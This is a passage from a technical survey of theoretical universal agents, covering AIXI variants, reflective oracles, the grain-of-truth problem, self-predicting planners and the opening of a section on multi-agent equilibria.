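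This condition is harder to meet than AIXI's. AIXI's true environment stays the same whatever prior a designer chooses. Here the true universe includes the agent, which calculates its policy from its prior, so changing the prior can change both the policy and the true universe.

The lamp example shows how this can go wrong. The agent knew only universe A, with an eager agent and a bright lamp, and universe B, with a reluctant agent and a dim lamp. It pressed every time and never learned that the lamp was usually dark. Suppose the agent cares only about whether the lamp lights next, and the designer adds the missing universe with a weight of one in a million. In that universe, the agent always presses and the lamp lights 10% of the time. After seven or eight presses that mostly leave the lamp dark, the new universe has enough weight to make pressing look bad. Not pressing is impossible in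 that universe, so the agent uses only A and B to predict what would happen if it didn't press. Light now seems more likely without a press than with one, so the agent stops pressing. The added universe is then no longer the true one, because it requires the agent to always press.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large list of hypotheses that still includes the true one when agents act on it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer. In 1993 they studied players who choose best replies to their own beliefs, where each player's beliefs give some weight to the strategies the others actually use.

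A small list of policies can include the best reply to any mixture of them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this holds if each player considers only policies that cooperate until some step $t$, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that it no longer holds if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. After a defection, it might then be worth cooperating again to see whether the other player does too. The best policy makes this test and acts on the result, but no policy on the list does. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find a rich class of policies that solves the grain of truth problem.

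### Why an optimal agent is missing from its own list

An agent's best response to a list of hypotheses is usually harder to compute than any hypothesis on the list. The philosopher Hilary Putnam devised a kind of sequence that can be used to prove this for predictors.

No program can calculate the forecasts of a predictor that dominates every computable sequence. Suppose one could. Then a second program could run the first and always output a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.6. (One of the two bits always has a probability of at most 0.5, and the margin allows for rounding.) The predictor would give the first $n$ bits of this sequence a probability of at most $0.6^n$, which shrinks towards zero. But the second program computes the sequence, so dominance requires the probability to stay above some positive constant, which is a contradiction.

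The same problem recurs with more powerful computers. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) considers giving every program access to a deterministic oracle, a device that answers questions that may be uncomputable, such as whether a given program halts, and always gives the same answer to the same question. The programs can then compute more, but predicting all of them also becomes harder, and none of them can compute the best predictor. A stronger oracle can compute that predictor's forecasts, but it also enlarges the class of programs, and no program in the larger class can compute the best predictor for that class.

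An optimal agent also has to choose the best action, and if two actions have equal values, the tie may be impossible to detect with any finite amount of calculation. A list of universes therefore normally omits any universe that contains the optimal planner for that list, and the planner's prior gives such a universe no weight.

### Joint AIXI in a world that copies its actions

Joint AIXI is the most direct attempt to put the agent among its hypotheses, since it applies the simplicity prior to actions and percepts together. But its actions come from planning, and its hypothesis class may contain no universe that generates them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask how well joint AIXI predicts percepts in the worst case, when the actions can be anything.

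They choose about the simplest environment there is. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the percept repeats it, so $e_t = a_t$. AIXI has this rule on its list. If the rule takes 20 bits, AIXI's mixture always gives the true percepts a total probability of at least $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, whatever the actions are. Now let $\rho$ be joint AIXI's mixture. Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 7 states that for some infinite sequence of actions,

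$$\mathrm{env}(\rho)(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \to 0$$

At infinitely many steps, joint AIXI's mixture gives the true percept a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, 132 such steps bring the product of the probabilities below AIXI's one in a million. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's (Theorem 8).

Joint AIXI has trouble here because it has no hypothesis that consists only of the copying rule. Each of its universes must also assign probabilities to the actions. One universe combines the copying rule with fair coin tosses for the actions, but whenever the agent acts, that universe loses weight to any universe that predicted the action better. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a harmful sequence in 2011. As Kusum describes it, they used the mixture's own predictions to choose each action, so that the mixture is unsure of the copy infinitely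 often.

A small change repairs much of the damage. At each step, one divides the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum:

$$\hat\rho(x \mid h) = \frac{\rho(x \mid h)}{\sum_{x'}\rho(x' \mid h)}$$

After this normalisation, the probability of the true percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment on AIXI's list that keeps producing percepts, whatever the agent does (Theorem 11).

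Normalising repairs the mixture without changing the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong percepts, so the wrong percept's probability must already have become negligible in the original mixture. The original error was that Joint AIXI's mixture kept assigning the missing probability to the history ending just after the action. An agent that treats such an ending as death might then choose its actions partly by how likely it thinks they are to be followed by any percept.

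Theorem 11 doesn't give a speed of learning, and it doesn't cover environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to them, but the question is open. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful sequence of actions, though there is no particular reason to expect it. An agent with a computable policy can't choose one in the copying world, because the universe that combines its policy with the copying rule is on the list and has positive weight. This argument doesn't rule out harmful sequences for joint AIXI, because its policy is generally not computable and, like those sequences, depends on the mixture's own predictions.

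### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, neither finishes, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. A halting oracle doesn't help, since it can answer questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that use the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that can answer such questions.

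A reflective oracle $O$ receives a program $M$, an input $h$ and a fraction $p$. It answers yes or no to the question of whether $M$ outputs 1 on input $h$ with a probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins, and it may consult $O$. If $M$ is certain to finish with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy two conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(M^O(h)=1) > p &\;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ always answers yes}\\
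P(M^O(h)=1) < p &\;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ always answers no}
\end{aligned}$$

If the two numbers are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers handle programs that would otherwise contradict it. Let $L$ be a program that queries the oracle on whether $L$ itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. (A standard technique gives a program access to its own code.) If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong, because $L$ would always output 0 if that answer were yes and 1 if it were no.

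Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability $y$, so $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-y$. If $1-y$ were greater than $\tfrac12$, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making $1-y$ equal to 0. If $1-y$ were less than $\tfrac12$, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making it 1. So $y$ must be $\tfrac12$. This is consistent because the oracle may answer at random only when $L$ outputs 1 with probability exactly $\tfrac12$.

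Putnam's argument fails here for the same reason. If a program uses the oracle to output the opposite of what a predictor forecasts, the predictor can forecast a probability of exactly one half. The oracle then answers the program's questions about the forecast at random, so the program's output is a fair coin toss and the forecast is correct.

The oracle also assigns output probabilities to programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle picks a number from 0.3 to 0.5 and answers as if the program output 1 with that probability. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so every program's probabilities add up to one. Another program can find these probabilities to any precision by querying the oracle on whether the probability of a 1 is above one half, then above a quarter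 or three quarters depending on the answer, and so on.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gives no way to find one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found an algorithm that approximates one in the limit. It lists all possible queries and builds a table of answers. At each stage it adds one query to the table and makes the answers more precise. It also runs the programs for one more step and checks whether the table is consistent with what they do. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back to an earlier stage and tries different answers. There are only finitely many options at each stage, and the table of a true reflective oracle would pass every check, so the algorithm returns to any given stage only finitely many times. Its answers therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle.

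A reflective oracle answers questions about arbitrary programs, but it can't determine whether a program halts, because it may treat a program that never finishes just like one that does. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that if every reflective oracle could be used to decide halting, some program could calculate in advance one of these oracles' answers about it and then do the opposite, with no randomness to resolve the contradiction.

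### A list that contains its own best agent

For a fixed reflective oracle, the hypotheses are all the universes that programs with access to this oracle can generate. They include every computable universe, a mixture that dominates all the hypotheses, and a policy that is optimal for this mixture.

The mixture needs a trick. To predict the next symbol, it must divide by the total probability that it has given to the history so far. This raises the same problem as the conversion env, since programs can't put a lower bound on such a ratio. Wyeth and colleagues solve this for policies, and Meulemans and colleagues adapt the solution to universes. The program for the mixture reads its own code and asks the oracle what probability $\rho(h)$ it has itself given to the history. It then outputs each possible next symbol $x$ with probability

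$$\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\frac{\lambda(h)}{\rho(h)}\,\lambda(x \mid h)$$

These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the oracle assigns the rest. The final prediction $\rho(x \mid h)$ is therefore at least as large as the sum. Multiplying both by $\rho(h)$ gives

$$\rho(hx) \ge \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(hx)$$

so $\rho$ dominates every universe on the list. The program never has to simulate itself, because it gets $\rho(h)$ from the oracle.

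To choose an action, the agent has to compare values that it can only approximate. It can do so with a single question to the oracle. For the actions left and right, it constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1 + V(\text{right}) - V(\text{left})\big)$$

and asks whether this is greater than one half. In the earlier example with one step remaining, left was worth 0.3 and right 0.2. The program outputs 1 with probability 0.45, so the oracle answers no and the agent goes left. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is fine. An agent with more actions compares them in pairs. It can even plan over an endless future, since discounting limits how much the rewards after any given step can add.

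The optimal agent, called reflective AIXI, is therefore a program of the same kind as its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if one or more such agents act in an environment that programs with the oracle can generate, the resulting universe is on the list (Theorem 5.29). The agent then has a grain of truth, and Theorem 3.11 applies. In the lamp example, the designer would no longer need to guess the agent's policy and add it by hand, because the list already contains a policy that is optimal under whichever permitted prior the designer chooses.

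Before this solution, the economist John Nachbar had proved that no class of policies could satisfy several reasonable conditions at once. One condition was that for every random policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy whose actions the random one always takes with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class does not meet this condition. One of its policies uses the oracle to find which action the $t$-th program on a list of all programs would take at step $t$, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on that list, so at some step it takes an action that the contrary policy never takes.

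Kusum shows that the oracle also repairs the failure in the copying world. Suppose we keep the mixture's predictions for actions but replace its predictions for percepts with the copying rule. With a reflective oracle, a program can calculate the mixture's predictions, so it can also generate this altered version. The altered version is therefore on the list and the mixture dominates it, which limits how much better than the mixture the copying rule can ever do at predicting percepts. Without the oracle, the altered version may not be on the list, so the argument fails.

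The same argument works for environments that involve chance, provided that a program can calculate their probabilities. The mixture's forecasts of the percepts converge to the true probabilities, whatever process chooses the actions. Kusum also bounds the errors. If $d_t$ is the error at step $t$ and $K$ is the length in bits of the rule's description, then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_t^2\Big] \le (K + C)\ln 2$$

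where $C$ is a constant. If $K + C$ is 100 bits, for example, the forecast is wrong by more than 0.1 at no more than about 3,500 steps on average. Kusum's result doesn't settle the question for the ordinary mixture without the oracle.

Agents with a grain of truth can still differ in what they treat their actions as evidence for. Fallenstein and colleagues gave the oracle to causal agents, while Meulemans and colleagues give it to agents that use the action-evidential rule. If all the universes on the list were deterministic, each action would rule out every universe in which the agent does something else. The agent would therefore act as if it were choosing which universe to live in, although its universe was fixed from the start. Its percepts would keep its beliefs about the actions it takes from becoming wishful thinking. But as with AIXI, a grain of truth wouldn't correct its beliefs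 about actions it never takes, so it might still explore too little to learn what is best.

### The reflective universal inductor

A reflective oracle assigns missing probability arbitrarily, which fits poorly with a simplicity prior. If a very short program runs forever without output, its large weight still counts towards whatever output the oracle picks. Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative in which this probability stays missing.

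Their oracle answers questions only about the agent's own mixture $\rho$, which Meulemans and colleagues call the reflective universal inductor. This mixture covers programs that may consult the same oracle. A query consists of a bit $b$, a history $h$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $\rho(b \mid h) > p$. As before, the oracle may answer at random if $\rho(b \mid h) = p$.

This definition is circular because the oracle's answers affect what the programs do, the programs determine the mixture, and the mixture determines which answers are correct. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by showing that there is a fixed point, meaning a set of answers that is correct about the mixture it produces. They don't know whether there is only one such set.

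The proof requires a limit on the number of queries. Before each output bit, a program must calculate, without using the oracle, how many queries it may make, and then stay within that number. The limit probably matters because, without it, a tiny change in the oracle can change the mixture a lot, and fixed-point arguments usually rely on continuity. For example, a program that repeats one question until it gets a yes is certain to finish eventually if the chance of a yes is one in a billion, but it never finishes if the chance is zero.

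| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | Any program that uses the oracle | The agent's mixture |
| Missing probability | The oracle assigns it to possible outputs | It stays missing |
| Queries for each output | Unlimited | Limited in advance |
| Priors of different agents | May differ | Must be the same |
| Planning | Endless future | A finite number of steps, approximately |

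The last difference follows from the limit on queries, because comparing two values exactly may take infinitely many. An agent that uses the inductor therefore looks $k_t$ steps ahead and accepts any action whose value is within $\epsilon_t$ of the best. The designer can let $k_t$ grow and $\epsilon_t$ shrink over time. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents, together with a suitable environment, again form a universe on the agents' own list (Theorem 5.31).

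Neither construction is clearly better. The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original idea and to current practice, where a system learns one predictive model and then consults it. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning. The oracles' arbitrary choices do little harm in computable worlds, because the agent's predictions still converge and the bound on its total prediction error still holds.

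Kusum's work brings the two approaches closer. With a reflective oracle, one can choose a dominating mixture whose predictions are enough to calculate every hypothesis on the list, so questions about this mixture can replace questions about all the programs. The construction stores information about each hypothesis in the mixture's predictions for particular histories, so recovering a hypothesis may require asking about histories that never occur.

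### Unlimited computation and a shared oracle

No machine can implement a reflective oracle. At best, it can run an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped and gets arbitrarily close to the oracle's answer if it runs long enough, without ever indicating how close it is. Wyeth and Hutter still consider reflective AIXI an excellent and possibly underrated approach, because it has such an algorithm and nobody has shown that exact AIXI does. They think its main weakness is that it assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to its own code. For example, a faster program would not help an agent that already has unlimited time to compute.

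Time limits also make the original problem less severe. An ordinary universal mixture leaves out predictors that only converge in the limit, such as another universal mixture. But as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out, an anytime algorithm that must stop after a fixed number of steps is an ordinary program. Its description consists of the algorithm and the time limit, and some enormous time limits take only a few bits to specify. The mixture's disadvantage against the algorithm can therefore become large only after an "unfathomable" amount of time. This suggests that an agent without an oracle could predict real, time-limited opponents reasonably well, although it would still have no exact model of itself.

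Another difficulty is that there are many reflective oracles. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 1, which makes the answer correct. Always answering no is also consistent, because the program then always outputs 0, and so is answering yes half the time. Each of these answers belongs to a different oracle, and the definition doesn't favour any of them. When several agents interact, the choice of oracle can determine what they do.

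The theorems also assume that all the agents in a world use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify as a model of people. They think it sensible for a single agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. They expect convergence even if the real world uses no oracle, as long as that world is among the agent's hypotheses. More speculatively, they suggest that a shared oracle might be a reasonable assumption for agents that cooperate to some degree, such as members of a common culture.

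## How far to plan, and whether to trust one's later choices

An agent with a self-model can predict its own later actions, but it doesn't have to use those predictions when it plans. AIXI, which has no self-model, and joint AIXI, which ignores the one it has, both assume that they will carry out their best plan. An agent can instead optimise only its next action and forecast the rest of its behaviour from experience. It then doesn't have to search through possible plans, and it can notice that it doesn't always do what it intended. But it may also underestimate how reliably it will follow a plan, and so reject plans that it would have carried out.

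### Two ways to value an action

Let $\rho$ be the agent's mixture of universes and $r$ the reward in percept $e$. With geometric discounting, an agent that plans its whole future gives action $a$ after history $h$ the value

$$Q^*(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e\mid ha)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(hae,a')\Big]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps values between 0 and 1. An agent that optimises only its next action uses

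$$Q(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e\mid ha)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \rho(a'\mid hae)\,Q(hae,a')\Big]$$

The only change is that an average under the self-model replaces the maximum. Meulemans and colleagues call this agent a one-step planner, but both formulas count rewards over the whole future.

The difference matters when an action is useful only for what the agent does next. In the earlier example with two buttons and two steps left, AIXI pressed right first, for an expected total of 0.64 against 0.6 for left, because it would use what it learned. Suppose a one-step planner expects to pick the better button on its second press with probability $q$. Pressing right first is then worth $0.26 + 0.38q$, and pressing left first $0.5 + 0.1q$. Information is worth less to this agent because it may not use it, so it tries right only if $q$ is above about 0.86.

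### Self-AIXI

Game-playing programs such as MuZero search ahead for good moves and learn to predict the moves that the search picks, so that less of the effort is wasted. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea to its limit with Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces planning with self-prediction.

Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture of environments $\xi$, whose weights change only when a percept arrives. The other is a mixture of policies $\zeta$, whose weights change only when the agent acts. The agent takes the action with the highest value on the assumption that $\zeta$ will choose all its later actions:

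$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

The best action is worth at least as much as the average action that $\zeta$ predicts, so each choice is a small improvement on the agent's forecast of itself. These choices become part of the history, and $\zeta$ learns to predict them. Its next forecast describes a better policy, which the agent improves on again. Catt and colleagues also tested computable approximations in five small environments. The self-predicting agent outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three and matched it in the other two.

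Their main theorem is that, in every environment on the list, Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI's value, measured by the mixture $\xi$, shrinks to zero. One of the proof's two assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in $\zeta$, since otherwise the self-model may never become accurate. Catt and colleagues gave no interesting class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues later supplied one by giving the policies access to a reflective oracle, with random choices between equally good actions.

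The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being sensible off-policy, concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the gap, after history $h$, between the best possible value and the value of what the agent predicts it will do. In the form in which the proof uses it, the assumption is that from some time on

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big] \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big], \qquad 1+\alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

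The left side looks at the action that leads to the largest gap, and the right side at the actions the agent really takes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap after any other action may be at most about 11% larger on average. If each choice is within $\beta$ of the best next action, the total gap is then below

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

For $\beta = 0.001$, this is about 0.018 when $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0.1 when $\alpha = 0.1$. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in exotic cases. But according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown this for any combination of policies and environments.

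### One set of beliefs instead of two

The one-step planner of Meulemans and colleagues differs from Self-AIXI in having a single mixture over universes, which can couple its beliefs about its policy and its environment. They also define a $k$-step planner, which optimises its next $k$ actions and leaves the rest to the self-model. Starting from $Q^1 = Q$,

$$Q^k(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e\mid ha)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{k-1}(hae,a')\Big]$$

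A five-step planner at first looks five steps ahead and predicts what it will do after that. Once its self-model has learned that it always plans five steps ahead, those predictions already include five steps of planning, so the agent in effect plans ten steps ahead. Once the self-model has learned this too, the agent in effect plans further still. This is the intuition for the paper's result that, under additional assumptions about the mixture, a $k$-step planner, for any $k$, comes to act like one that plans its whole future.

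In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) gives the one-step rule a universal prior, which is a mixture of all the universes that programs with a reflective oracle can generate. The resulting agent is called self-reflective AIXI.

Wyeth also argues that, with such an oracle, it hardly matters whether beliefs are separate or joint. A program can use $\zeta$ to choose actions and $\xi$ to produce percepts, so the combination $\xi^\zeta$ is one of the universes in $\rho$. In the other direction, a program with the oracle can compute $\rho$'s predictions for percepts alone, which makes them one of the environments in $\xi$. Its predictions for actions alone are likewise one of the policies in $\zeta$. Therefore, for some positive constants $c$ and $c'$ and every history $h$,

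$$\rho(h) \ge c\;\xi^{\zeta}(h) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \xi^{\zeta}(h) \ge c'\,\rho(h)$$

If the two halves of $\rho$ each have prior weight $2^{-20}$, then $c' = 2^{-40}$, and using separate beliefs adds at most 40 bits to the agent's lifetime log loss. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and that self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. This argument, like Kusum's about the copying world, fails without the oracle.

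However, beliefs that are within a constant factor of each other can still lead to different decisions. In the lamp example, the coupled and uncoupled distributions are within a constant factor of each other in the first round, but coupled beliefs gave a probability of light of 0.82 after the first press and uncoupled beliefs gave 0.5.

### A robot that radiation scrambles

An agent that predicts its own actions has a clear advantage when it can't rely on its hardware. Nate Soares earlier imagined a box of prizes that destroys itself if the agent's thinking gives off too much heat. Wyeth finds that example weak, because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn how they affect the box. The problem is harder when the agent loses control of its hardware.

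Suppose a robot cleans up after a nuclear accident. At the start of each shift, it chooses between two rooms. Cleaning the cold room earns a reward of 0.7. Cleaning the hot room earns 1, but half the time the robot chooses it, radiation flips some bits and the robot drives into a wall, earning 0. The robot's record shows what its motors did.

AIXI learns correctly that cleaning the hot room gives a reward of 1 and that driving into the wall gives 0. It plans to enter and then clean, so it expects 1. When it drives into the wall, it treats this as a bad move that is no evidence of what it will do next time. It goes back every shift, always intending to clean, and averages 0.5. A one-step planner learns that it cleans only half the time once it is in the hot room, so it values entering at 0.5 and goes to the cold room. A planner that looks two steps ahead makes the same mistake as AIXI, because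 it optimises the entry and the cleaning together.

Wyeth had earlier worked out another solution with Hutter, which he now calls hardened AIXI. This agent ignores its record of past actions. At every step it recomputes, from the start, what it would have done given the percepts it received:

$$a^*_k = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{k-1}e_{k-1})$$

Hardened AIXI then plans from the history that pairs these intended actions with the real percepts. In that history, the robot always tries to clean the hot room and is rewarded half the time, so the reward rate looks like an ordinary fact about the room. If a program can compute how the actions are scrambled, hardened AIXI does exactly as well as AIXI would in a world whose rules included the scrambling. It can also learn from minor tampering that serious damage to its hardware would be bad.

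Recomputing past choices multiplies the computation time at step $t$ by about $t$. Also, a real machine could only approximate AIXI's choices. If it later got more computing power, its old choices would no longer match the recomputed ones, and it might mistake its earlier errors for tampering.

The agents also differ if somebody has crossed two wires, so that each of two commands produces the other action:

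| Agent | Hot room | Crossed wires |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | keeps going in | keeps giving the wrong command |
| Hardened AIXI | stays out | learns to give the other command |
| One-step planner | stays out | keeps giving the wrong command |

Wyeth doesn't think the last entry counts much against self-reflective AIXI. On this view, a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to happen, assuming the agent has control. If the scrambling is only noise, with the same small chance of replacing any action by another, the agent still picks the best action and allows for the noise in its later behaviour.

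### Sink or swim

The same self-doubt can keep an agent from a safe plan. In Wyeth's example, an agent on one island would prefer to be on another, and it swims very well. But once in the water it could also choose to sink, and it would much rather stay on the first island than drown.

AIXI plans to jump in and swim, and does so. A one-step planner jumps only if it trusts itself to swim afterwards. Let reaching the other island be worth 1, drowning 0 and staying $s$, and ignore discounting. If $p$ is the probability that the agent gives to swimming once it has jumped, it jumps only if $p > s$. If the crossing takes $n$ strokes, and the agent gives each the same probability, it needs a probability above $s^{1/n}$ for each stroke:

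| Value of staying | Trust needed for the crossing | For each of 10 strokes | For each of 100 strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

An agent that plans further ahead needs to trust its later choices less. If one stroke is enough, a two-step planner jumps regardless of what its self-model predicts, because it optimises both the jump and the stroke. But the same planner keeps driving into the wall of the hot room. Wyeth sees this tradeoff as inherent, because an agent built to assume that it will follow its plans can't learn that something sometimes prevents it from doing so.

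The agent's choice also depends on whether it counts the jump as evidence about itself. Suppose its self-model gives equal weight to two policies. One jumps 90% of the time and then swims, and the other jumps 10% of the time and then sinks. If the agent updates these weights on the jump it is considering, its probability of swimming after jumping is 0.9. If it leaves them alone, the probability is 0.5. Staying is worth 0.6, so the agent jumps only if it updates. Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the agent updates. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one of Catt and colleagues' equations doesn't update on the action under consideration, which would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal agent, but they think this was probably unintended.

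### The self-trust theorem and its gap

A one-step planner that correctly predicts its own choices after every possible history is optimal. It knows that it would swim, so it jumps. Wyeth tried to show that an agent that is almost sure of itself is almost optimal. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, without any randomness, and $\pi_S$ the agent's actual policy. The proposed theorem is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, if

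$$\rho(h) \ge (1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S}(h) \quad\text{for every history } h,$$

then the value of $\pi_S$ in $\mu$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The agent wouldn't have to assume that it acts well, only that it will keep choosing by the same rule.

This seems plausible at first. An agent that thinks it is 99% likely to swim after jumping will stay only if staying is worth at least 0.99, so it loses at most 0.01 by distrusting itself.

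Wyeth also had to show that the agent's trust would last. In an environment without randomness, percepts never count against the true hypothesis, but the agent's own actions can. When two actions are equally good, the agent chooses between them at random, and a rival hypothesis that happens to predict the choice doubles its odds relative to the true hypothesis. Seven such predictions in a row would turn odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the true hypothesis into odds slightly against it. For the stronger claim that the agent stays near-optimal at all times, Wyeth therefore assumed that there is always exactly one best action.

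Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The problem is in the first lemma, which was supposed to show that the agent never seriously underestimates an action's value. The proof assumes that the agent's later choices are the best available because the agent always picks the action with the highest value. But the agent picks the action with the highest *estimated* value, and its estimates for actions it doesn't take can be far too low. The condition on $\rho$ doesn't prevent this, because $\mu^{\pi_S}$ gives those actions no probability.

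A small mixture shows how bad this can be. Let staying be worth 0.6, and let one stroke be enough to cross.

| Universe | Weight | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.99 | stays on the island |
| Sinker | 0.009 | jumps and sinks |
| Swimmer | 0.001 | jumps and swims |

Jumping would rule out the true universe and leave a probability of $0.001/0.010 = 0.1$ that the agent will swim. The agent therefore values the jump at 0.1 and stays, as the true universe predicts. If somebody threw it into the water, it would compare swimming, worth 1, with sinking, worth 0, and would swim. So jumping is really worth 1, and the agent forgoes 0.4 by staying.

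The mixture meets the theorem's condition with $\delta = 0.01$. Dividing the two smaller weights by a million changes nothing, since only their ratio matters after a jump. A correct theorem would therefore need a further condition on what the agent believes about itself after actions it doesn't take. Wyeth also doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might allow a repair.

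The sensible off-policy condition rules this example out. The gap between the best value and the predicted one is 0.9 after jumping but at most 0.4 after staying, so the gap after jumping is much more than 11% larger. Assuming the condition is more or less assuming that the agent knows it would swim, which is why Wyeth objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion".

### When short planners catch up with AIXI

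*A Model-Free Universal AI* adds random exploration to Self-AIXI in the same way as to AIQI, with exploration rate $\tau$, so that the agent can learn the results of actions it would not otherwise take. The proof still needs the agent's own policy to be in its class, but no longer needs the sensible off-policy condition. The agent's value eventually comes within a fixed margin of the best possible. Following the proof through gives a margin of about $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.02 for $\tau = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

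The proof relies on exploration, which gives every short departure from the agent's usual behaviour a positive probability, so the convergence theorem also covers those departures. Discounting makes long departures unimportant. With two actions and $\tau = 0.01$, any particular sequence of three actions has a probability of at least $0.005^3$, or one in eight million, so the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful.

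If the choice on the island comes up repeatedly and drowning isn't final, the agent jumps by accident about once in 200 times, learns that it nearly always swims after jumping, and starts to jump on purpose. But it never stops exploring, so on a crossing of ten strokes, with a 0.5% chance of sinking at each, it drowns about 5% of the time. If drowning is final, that is a large risk to take to learn about its own behavior. The result doesn't repair Wyeth's theorem, which is about an agent that doesn't explore.

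The conditions for the different agents compare as follows:

| Agent | What the result assumes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Self-AIXI | own policy in its class; sensible off-policy | expected shortfall from AIXI vanishes |
| Self-AIXI with exploration | own policy in its class | eventually within a fixed margin of the best |
| $k$-step planner | a grain of truth; additional assumptions about the mixture | approaches full planning |
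| Self-reflective AIXI | weight of at least $1-\delta$ on the true universe | near-optimal, but the proof fails |

A grain of truth isn't enough by itself for the $k$-step planner. The island mixture has one, since the true universe has a weight of 0.99, and the one-step planner still never jumps. A planner with a larger $k$ fails in the same way if the crossing is longer. Suppose the planner looks ten steps ahead, the crossing takes ten strokes, and the sinker gives up on the last one. The planner optimises the jump and nine strokes, leaves the final stroke to its self-model, and stays on the island. Its planning horizon doesn't double, because the self-model learns only from what the agent does, and the agent never gets into the water.

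## What several such agents do when they meet

An agent with a grain of truth learns to predict its history even when other learning agents help to produce it. If every agent predicts well and acts on its predictions, their behaviour should settle into a stable pattern, called an equilibrium. Ordinary Bayesian agents in repeated games come close to a Nash equilibrium, the best-known kind. Agents that treat their own moves as evidence can settle into other patterns, some better for everyone and some worse.

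### Ordinary Bayesian agents in repeated games

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to the policies the others actually follow. In the prisoner's dilemma Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. When the game is played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

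Players who are still learning don't know each other's policies, so Kalai and Lehrer defined a weaker notion, the subjective Nash equilibrium. Each player makes a best reply to its own beliefs, which give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens but may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. In the approximate version, the probabilities for what actually happens may be off by up to $\epsilon$.

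Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which the players see every move and know their own payoffs. If every player has a grain of truth, then for any $\epsilon$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\epsilon$, they are in an $\epsilon$-subjective Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. This follows because their predictions converge. Kalai and Lehrer also proved that in these games such players behave almost exactly as they would in some $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching policies.

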